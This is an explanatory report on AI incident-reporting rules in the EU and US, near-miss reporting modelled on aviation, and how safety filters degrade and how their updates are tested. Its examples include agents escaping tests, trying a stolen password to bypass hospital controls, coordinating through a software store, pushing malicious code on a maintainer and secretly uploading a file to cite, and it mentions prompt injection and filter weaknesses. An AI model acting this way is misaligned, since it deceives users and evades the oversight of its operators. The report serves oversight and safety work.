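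The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report any serious incident to the regulator of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider finds that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

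The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague, but the definition clearly requires one of these outcomes to have occurred, so the failed login doesn't qualify.

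Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to a guide from the Spanish regulator, AESIA, a hospital that finds a serious incident must tell the provider, or report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred, so it could cover a near miss.

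However, the deployers' duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. Stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay affects Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the classification rules. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, and the amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, does not postpone them. A regulator would probably struggle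 to enforce the reporting duty until the classification rules apply.

Even after that date, the rules will cover systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The reporting rules also fit incidents involving several AI systems badly. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. On the ward, one company's agent might round a dose up and another's might convert the units twice. Each provider could reasonably argue that the other's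 system caused the harm.

### EU rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these companies to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

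The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it. The first report is due within two days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies do not have to report a near miss on its own, but a report on a serious incident should include any data they have on related near misses.

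These rules are already in force. According to the timetable in Eduverse, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and the article on fines since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI has reported incidents to the Commission, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. In September, Hennis doubted that the EU AI Act required one of OpenAI's reports (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Herbosch concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026). For example, an agent that escapes a test and damages nothing doesn't fit the definition of a serious incident very well. The Commission can question a company even when the company's duty to report is unclear.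 In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### State laws in the US

CNA reported in September 2026 that the US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

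The Institute for Law & AI notes that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The institute thinks it is far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in met any of these conditions.

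The hospital's agent injured nobody. It tried to bypass the hospital's controls, not the developer's, so the incident almost certainly falls outside the fourth category too.

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as TensorFeed also notes, and from 2027 that office will publish an anonymised summary each year. In New York, the limit is 72 hours, and the report goes to a new office within the state's financial regulator. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* asks why the EU can't enforce 72-hour reporting as well. The EU's limit is already shorter than that for disruption of critical infrastructure, but it is 15 days for most serious harm.

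Older US laws written for other purposes cover some AI incidents. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leak. CNA points out that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

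### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, 11 days after it acknowledged the DseWiki episode. The framework covers "misalignment" whether or not it has harmed anyone. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes misalignment as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

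Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they put the case on one of three tracks:

- If it needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs more technical work, the target is 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including some where OpenAI may have to notify other organisations, have no fixed deadline.

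The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a complex case under the framework, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident where outsiders most need a prompt warning.

Reports under the framework include small faults that no law would cover. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that ran code to calculate an answer about the sizes of lakes. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it, without telling the user what it had done. Each published report describes what happened and any harm. It also explains how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, which few incident records do.

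### Guidance from three US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers can use them too. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", which MeriTalk explains is the Trump administration's term for it.

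The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the document's two main definitions. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The hospital's failed login looks like a near-miss, but it could also be called an incident, because using someone else's password breaks hospital policy even if the login fails.

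The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

| Stage | Practices | Some of what they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents as little access as possible; assess the risks before each run; expect agents to find any weakness |
| Detect | 3–4 | Monitor the agent, its software, the computer and the network; test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5–6 | Keep logs that nobody can alter; shut down the agent and pause similar ones |
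| Recover | 7 | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected organisations, the government and the public |

The reporting practices go further than the state laws. Under them, an operator should notify every organisation whose systems its agent compromised, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target, and give each organisation's security staff timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal duties, the operator should also voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The agencies hope to receive reports of near misses like the one at OpenAI, where agents used an internal software store as a message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should share details with the public, where appropriate,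 as early as feasible.

A wrong answer from a chatbot is not an uninstructed action, so these definitions would not cover the dose the nurse caught. NIST may cover such cases later, but it has set no deadline. MeriTalk reports that the agency plans to update its general incident response guide and is considering a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that could cause harm.

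### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes three kinds of information the forum shares: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as signs of an attack; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

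This sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, whereas a legally required report normally goes from a company to an authority after something has gone wrong. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. Its channels could help a developer learn that a rival's model has a weakness its own may share, which was one of the gaps in the existing reporting forms. Hospitals, patients and university groups get nothing directly from the forum.

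### The main arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national regulator | Serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No | Nothing automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer of a highly capable model to the AI Office | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days for signatories | Only as supporting data | Nothing automatically |
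| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only some cases of deception | Anonymised yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to a state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Only some cases of deception | The office's yearly report |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI to the public | Misalignment that staff choose to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Yes, at OpenAI's discretion | The published reports |
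| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Operator to affected organisations, agencies and the public | Significant uninstructed action by an agent | None fixed | Yes, voluntarily | Whatever the operator thinks appropriate |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies to each other | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | None | Possibly | Nothing routinely |

The laws set deadlines but mostly don't cover near misses, while the voluntary schemes cover near misses but leave most of the timing to the company. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that since 2023 China has required AI services to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

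### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

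The following year the US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a scheme for reporting such events. Many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report near misses and hazards to NASA. NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for more information. They then remove names and other identifying details and add the report to a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, even if the FAA hears about it from someone else.

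This gives pilots a personal reason to report near misses. The pharmacist has no similar reason to report the failed login, and may worry that the hospital will ask why the password was in a shared file.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used seven points of comparison, including who reports, whether the law requires it, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens after a report is made.

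The most important choice in designing an incident reporting system is its purpose. A system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies to account for harm, but Wei and Heim found that few systems do both. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to a regulator if it expects a fine. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems when a government wants both.

For AI, this favours a narrow legal duty to report serious harm and a separate, confidential channel for near misses. NIST would be well suited to run the confidential channel because, like NASA, it does not fine anyone. Companies may be more nervous about sending reports to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

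Confidential reporting would protect hospitals better than developers. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A report of an agent attacking a software platform during a hacking test would probably reveal its source even without a name. A report about a failed login could come from almost any of thousands of hospitals.

It also helps to collect reports from several kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

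After an AI incident, the developer may similarly hold the agent's reasoning, the host the network records and the hospital a record of the failed login. The laws in California and New York require only developers to report, so they don't cover what the host and the hospital know. The drawback of separate channels is that someone must recognise when several reports concern the same event. Wei and Heim mention a shared reporting standard as one way to make this easier.

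Eight of the nine industries have official or industry systems in addition to any independent databases. Wei and Heim consider the existing AI databases a good first step but think they need more support from companies and governments to be useful for learning.

### Honest reports and legal risk

A frank report can be used as evidence against the company that writes it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins warns that the company may also face claims from affected users. Companies therefore have reason to report on time but write as little as possible. The National Law Review advises companies to consider running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can keep some documents out of court.

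People who favour protecting reporters point to aviation, where pilots describe their own mistakes because they can do so fairly safely. The Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating, according to act legal, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about the regulator, but it doesn't stop an injured person from using the facts in a lawsuit.

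The other side replies that injured people need those facts, and that a large company should not escape liability by reporting its own negligence. NASA's system protects individual workers, who have much more to lose from a penalty than a large company does. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the threshold for some of the law's duties.

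The case for liability is stronger when there is serious harm, because there is a victim to compensate. For near misses, it makes sense to protect the report but keep the company liable for any later harm. If the hospital's agent succeeds with the password next time, a patient's lawyer could still use the hospital's logs.

### How soon to report

The workshop slides on the Frontier Model Forum warn against deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis. People who report in a hurry may blame the wrong component. The hospital, for example, might blame the model when the fault was an outdated drug guide. Outsiders reply that a slow investigation leaves them exposed, as the Australian government was during the 30 days before OpenAI told it about the Medicare breach.

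Reporting in stages largely meets both concerns. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, already requires this. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same deadlines apply to the first two reports of a severe security incident, with a final report due a month later.

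Every such deadline depends on when the company becomes "aware". In the earlier example of the inflated dose, a nurse noticed one wrong figure on 10 June and the pharmacist saw the pattern on 17 June. If the dose had seriously harmed a patient, the AI Act's 15 days would end on 25 June or 2 July, depending on whose knowledge counted. Under guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer becomes aware once it is reasonably certain of the problem after an initial assessment. If a similar test applied to AI, the 15 days would more likely start on the pharmacist's date.

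These deadlines also don't address slow detection. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and none of those days would have counted toward a 15-day deadline. A company that monitors its systems badly may even find it easier to comply, because it becomes aware of fewer incidents. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is meant to prevent this, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

### Publishing incidents without helping attackers

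OpenAI justified its framework partly by saying that people outside AI companies need evidence they can examine for themselves. Publication also lets other developers check for the same fault and researchers find errors in a company's account. But the details may show attackers what works. Logs can also contain private information, and MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried about how to preserve prompts, answers and records of tool use without exposing it.

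Most of this conflict is about particular details, which a company can often leave out when it publishes an incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, calls for a standard record of near misses that covers what the agent was supposed to do, what boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what effects it had. The hospital could complete such a record without revealing a password or a patient's name.

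The article's main example comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute published an account on 4 August and found no resulting harm. The 8% rate is a poor guide to commercial products because the institute had deliberately turned off some safeguards. Other maintainers could still learn from the attempt without seeing the code.

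Jailbreaks are the main exception, since the wording is often the whole attack.

### Who decides what counts

Voluntary schemes let companies decide which incidents to disclose. One reason OpenAI gave for not disclosing the DseWiki episode was that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

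Resemblance to an earlier case is a weak reason for a company not to publish an incident. If the same behaviour happens again, the first repair may have failed, and outsiders learn more from the second incident than from the first. Companies can still reasonably argue for some discretion, because models do odd things constantly and publishing all of them would bury the important cases. Staff who know the system are also well placed to see which cases are new.

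According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI accepts that its criteria need work and plans to develop more objective ones with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

Legal definitions reduce a company's discretion but don't remove it. Under Article 73, the provider judges whether its system is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. Under the US agencies' definition, someone has to decide which uninstructed actions are "significant". A regulator could check these decisions by asking for a list of the cases a company chose not to report, with a line or two on each, but none of these arrangements routinely requires one.

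### Telling the people affected

Article 73 and the state laws require reports to authorities but not to those harmed, such as the patient who received the wrong dose or the company whose website an agent attacked. Data protection or medical rules may require someone to tell them. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to inform affected users as well as the authorities.

Under the US agencies' practices, operators should notify affected organisations, but a security executive writing in TechRadar argues that the practices neglect the victims. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of agents acting without authorisation, about half of which reached outside organisations. None of those organisations was training or testing an agent, so the guidance was not written for them. He wants organisations to keep their own logs where no agent can reach them, and to check an agent's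 account of its actions. His company sells security services, but his advice is sensible for hospitals too.

He also objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions for an AI in text it will read. If a stranger hid an instruction in a patient's file and the hospital's agent obeyed it, the event would not count, even though the patient would be in the same danger as if the agent had taken the same action without an attack. The exclusion has some logic, because an attack calls for a different investigation and ordinary cybersecurity rules may already cover it.

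Developers sometimes have good reasons to wait before telling outsiders about an incident. They may not know whose system an agent reached, or whether it did anything there. Once they know whose system it was, though, they can send the owner a short early warning and say what is still uncertain.

### Who would hear about the failed login

Suppose the hospital's agent runs on an OpenAI model and each arrangement is in force where the hospital is located. The pharmacist tells the hospital's IT staff about the failed login.

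| Arrangement | Who must hear about it | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Nobody | The regulator, if the provider volunteers a report |
| EU AI Act, Article 26, once it applies | The provider and the regulator, if the agent is high-risk and the hospital thinks normal use is dangerous | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Nobody | The AI Office, if a related serious incident follows |
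| California and New York | Nobody | The state, if OpenAI volunteers a report |
| OpenAI's framework | Nobody | The public, if OpenAI learns of it and decides to publish |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Nobody | NIST, the NSA and other organisations, if the hospital or OpenAI follows the practices |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Other developers, if OpenAI thinks it reveals a weakness |

Article 26 is the only entry with a binding duty, and that duty depends on the hospital's judgement about the risk. If EU law treats the agent as a medical device, its manufacturer may also have to report the event under the device rules, which cover malfunctions that might have led to serious harm.

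Most of the other routes depend on OpenAI finding out. Its monitors might flag the agent's attempt to use the password, but OpenAI's promises to business customers can limit what it may read. Otherwise, the hospital has to tell the company that sold it the agent, which then has to tell OpenAI.

Under a scheme like aviation's, the pharmacist could report the failed login directly to a neutral body, which would remove the hospital's name and warn every other hospital that uses the agent. Those hospitals could then require the phone code before the agent tried the same thing on their wards.

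## How safety filters wear out and how updates are tested

A safety filter that passes every test before release can miss much more harmful text a year later, even if nobody has changed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, that AI systems and the ways people misuse them keep changing, so safeguards need continual testing and refinement.

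A decline in a safety filter's accuracy is easy to overlook. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives the example of a filter whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The filter keeps returning scores as usual, and the operator may not learn of the problem until someone checks a sample of its decisions days or weeks later.

### Why a filter that passed its tests can fail later

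People find new targets for abuse and new ways to phrase it. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on older online comments and tested it on comments from 2017. The overall wording had hardly changed, so a monitor that compared the text of the two periods raised no alarm. But the share of comments that attacked people's identity had risen by about three percentage points, and the share that were toxic but got past the filter had risen by about one point.

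A harder test used hate speech that people had written to be difficult for classifiers. The filter's recall was 71%, and an update using 800 selected examples raised it to 85%. The published figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so the updated filter caught more hate speech partly because it flagged more comments overall. The text monitor again raised no alarm, though it came close to its alarm level. A monitor that counted missed toxic comments did raise an alarm, but it needed a correct label for every comment, which nobody has for live traffic.

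Harmless changes in traffic can matter too. If a hospital opens its staff chatbot to patients, a filter tested on nurses' short questions will receive long messages from worried people, and the old accuracy figures may no longer apply. Leong tested an alarm that compares a filter's recent scores with its earlier ones. It detected 87% of the changes, but most of these were switches from harmless prompts to mainly harmful ones, which should be fairly easy to notice. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the operator recalibrated the alarm on similar traffic.

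The model behind the filter may also change. Some filters read a model's internal activity, as OpenAI's activation probes do. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) notes that filters built on a model's internal representation of text typically assume that an update will leave that representation almost the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested filters on 16 updates to public models. They set each filter to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the filter.

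In 10 of 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test the filter became much too lenient, and its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users would be less likely to complain about a lenient filter than about one that flags harmless content.

The AUC barely moved in any of these tests, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. For example, a filter might block anything that scores above 5, when harmless prompts score about 2 and harmful prompts about 6. If a new model lowers every score by 2, the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, but they now score 4 and get through. A developer who checks only the AUC after an update will miss this.

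Shire and Kim found a partial remedy that takes little work. They ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of them again. This restored the false positive rate in all nine tests where they tried it, but it doesn't guarantee that recall will be as good as before. Checking recall requires a set of known harmful prompts.

A filter's settings can also make it fail. Some filters are reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before giving a score. When Leong limited three such models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts because they ran out of tokens first. Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would let everything through.

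An update can improve a filter's detection of one category of harmful content and worsen its detection of another. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 threats of violence and 80 of 100 messages that encourage self-harm, and after an update it catches 95 and 70. The update would pass a test that measures only overall recall, which rises from 80% to 82.5%, even though the filter now misses 30 messages that encourage self-harm instead of 20.

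### From an alarm to a tested repair

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, describe a maintenance loop for a deployer that has a ready-made filter and its own written safety policy. They add probes that read the filter's internal activity and estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the policy. The system reverses a verdict when the estimated chance of error is above 50%. It uses one probe to catch harmful texts that the filter passed and another to catch harmless texts that it blocked.

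The probes also provide the alarm that starts the loop:

1. The monitor counts doubtful verdicts, separately for passed and blocked texts, and raises an alarm if either count stays above its usual rate. Counting blocked texts alone would not work, because the harmful texts that a filter misses are among those it passes.
2. The deployer records the current mixture of traffic and draws an audit sample of 300 items to match it. If a new kind of misuse makes up 11.5% of traffic, about 35 of the 300 items will be of that kind. A person or an AI judge then labels every item according to the policy.
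3. Some of the labelled items train an updated probe. The others calibrate it, so that about 80% of the verdicts it rates as 80% likely to be right really are right. The two groups stay separate because a probe tends to look too accurate on the examples it learned from.
4. The deployer tests the updated probe on another 300 labelled items with the same mixture, none of which played any part in training or calibration.
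5. The update passes if recall is no more than five percentage points below its level before the traffic changed, and the share of harmless items blocked is no more than five points above its earlier level.
6. If the update fails, the deployer labels another 300 items for training and calibration and tries again. After four failed attempts, the case escalates to retraining the filter itself.

The five-point tolerances are fairly generous. In one run, the system started with a recall of 81.1% and blocked 1.9% of harmless items. An update could pass with a recall of 76.1% while blocking 6.9% of harmless items, more than three times as many as before.

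The standard also resets after each repair, so the next update has to match the repaired system, not the original. Three repairs in a row could each lose five points of recall and still pass, lowering it from 81% to 66%. A deployer can prevent this by also comparing every update with the first version.

### How well the loop worked

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, using recorded prompts and answers. They kept ten categories of misuse, such as fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' training. They then introduced one category at a time, raising its share of traffic steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items.

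The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 such items would have arrived. A category that stayed at 1% of traffic might never set off the alarm, even though it could amount to thousands of requests a day on a large service.

The probes also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs where traffic had not changed. A simpler monitor that compared the filter's scores, much like Leong's, detected all 100 campaigns slightly later, at a median rate of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 runs. The probes are therefore more useful for repairs than for detecting campaigns.

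In a separate set of 100 cases, the loop produced an acceptable repair in 79, including 64 on the first audit. It escalated the other 21. The median case needed 600 labels, including the 300 for the test. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the limit on labels and used all their data, repairs rose to 87, so more labelling would not have solved most of the remaining problems.

Calling all 79 cases "repaired" is slightly misleading. Recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The test checks only whether a system meets the earlier standard, so some of these systems may have met it before the update.

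The test is also small. One of the 300-item test sets contained only 47 harmful items, so each miss lowered measured recall by about two points. With a test set like that, an update whose true recall had fallen to 71% would still pass an 81% standard about one time in four. Reducing the typical error in measured recall to two points would take about 400 harmful items, which means labeling roughly 2,550 items if the same share are harmful.

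A good update can also fail a test by chance. Sandoval and Topcu took the final step, retraining the filter, in one case where no repair had passed. Retraining raised the filter's own recall by 6.3 points but also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 4.7% to 7.5%, usually over the limit. Adding a newly trained probe lowered that share to about 3%, and the combination passed in all five repetitions on a larger test of 2,820 items. But the old filter with an updated probe also passed the larger test, so the retraining may not have been necessary.

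The loop can also become less sensitive to misuse over time, because after each repair the monitor counts the latest kind of misuse as normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested five sequences of successive campaigns, each sequence on a single system. Three ended when a case escalated. The other two ended when a new campaign raised no alarm. By then, earlier misuse made up 54% of the monitor's reference traffic in one sequence and 43% in the other. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the filter was missing anything. Regular audits of random samples would help because they do not depend on an alarm.

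These experiments tested one filter on short English exchanges, and the researchers controlled when each kind of misuse appeared and how fast it grew. Real misuse may appear suddenly or in several forms at once. The method also requires access to the filter's internal activity, which a hospital that rents its filter through a cloud service probably doesn't have.

### Keeping proposals and approvals separate

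In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, the same AI judge labelled both the training and test items. It agreed with human labels about 93% of the time on this data. But if the judge consistently misread one part of the policy, the probe would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with more checks, which Uber uses to update the filters on its customer-service agents and other AI products. Each agent has lists of requests and answers to allow or block, and a language model applies them to every message. Most updates therefore change the lists but not the model.

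New attacks, new product features or confirmed mistakes can prompt an update, but they never change the live lists automatically. Uber first divides the examples into one group for finding problems and others for testing solutions. Near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation stay in the same group, because otherwise a proposed rule could pass testing by matching a sentence it was based on.

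For real messages that have no label, a stronger AI model judges whether the filter should allow them, without seeing the filter's decision. Cases where the two disagree go to independent review, along with a sample of those where they agree, in case both are wrong.

A separate "proposer" looks for patterns in the errors and drafts new lists. It cannot change the labels, approve its own draft or alter the live system. These limits remove the easiest ways to make a bad update look good, such as relabelling the cases the update gets wrong.

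The draft must meet set standards on three collections of examples: clear cases that any version should get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of real traffic. An independent person then reviews it. If it passes, it runs in "shadow mode", where it checks real messages without affecting what users see. Uber then applies it to a limited share of traffic and can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

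Pal and colleagues warn against using block rates as error rates. If a new version of a filter blocks 4% of messages instead of 3%, it may be catching more misuse or blocking more legitimate messages, and testers need labelled examples to tell which.

In their own tests, one update caught more messages outside an agent's purpose but more than doubled the rate of false alarms. On a set of 2,000 messages, the best list of allowed requests caught 93.5% of messages outside the agent's purpose and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised these rates to 96.8% and 8.2%.

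Pal and colleagues report that, in live use, the filters block fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allow fewer than 2% of the messages they should stop. They don't report how many proposals failed the tests or the human review, so it is hard to tell how much the separation of roles contributes to these results. Uber also keeps one central list of known attacks for all its agents, so an attack found on one agent can quickly be blocked on the rest. However, a badly worded entry would cause false alarms on all of them.

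### How much time a developer has to respond

Neither process sets a deadline for fixing a filter. A developer could set one by working out how long it would take for a weakened filter to let through an unacceptable amount of harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do this for an imaginary developer whose AI could help an inexperienced person cause large-scale harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

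The developer first sets a risk threshold, such as a number of expected deaths per year. Before and after release, paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take. A mathematical model combines these times with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt to cause harm, how much effort they would put in and how likely they would be to succeed. Government institutes also measure the effort needed to get past safeguards, but here the developer uses the result to decide whether to act. If the model forecasts a risk above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the AI.

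Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Risk took three months to reach the threshold, because the kind of harm they consider requires a long project. The deadline works if

time to notice + time to respond < time for risk to reach the threshold

Allowing one month for the response leaves the developer two months to notice the failure. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. With a 30-day response, a developer that noticed a failed filter after 54 days would finish about a week before the three months were up, and one that noticed after 72 days would finish about 11 days late. Continuous testing is meant to prevent such delays.

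The three-month estimate also depends on several assumptions. The simulation assumes that news of the failure would not lead more people to attempt harm or to start sooner. The risk model assumes that nobody can succeed in less than two weeks, and the wider argument holds only if testers are at least as capable as the people they imitate. Clymer and colleagues call the model's inputs highly uncertain. A developer should therefore treat three months as a rough estimate and try to respond much faster.

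Responding quickly to newly discovered weaknesses can conflict with testing updates properly. The imaginary developer retrains its filters every 24 hours, which leaves little time for human review, shadow mode and a limited release. One solution is to restrict the affected feature immediately, even if this inconveniences some legitimate users, and keep the restriction until a permanent repair has passed its tests.

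Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that happen too quickly for this approach. A wrong drug dose, for example, could injure the first patient who receives it. A hospital therefore needs to be able to switch off the chatbot as soon as a pharmacist sees the problem, and to have the printed guide ready on the ward.

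## Maintenance and update records as a check on safety filters

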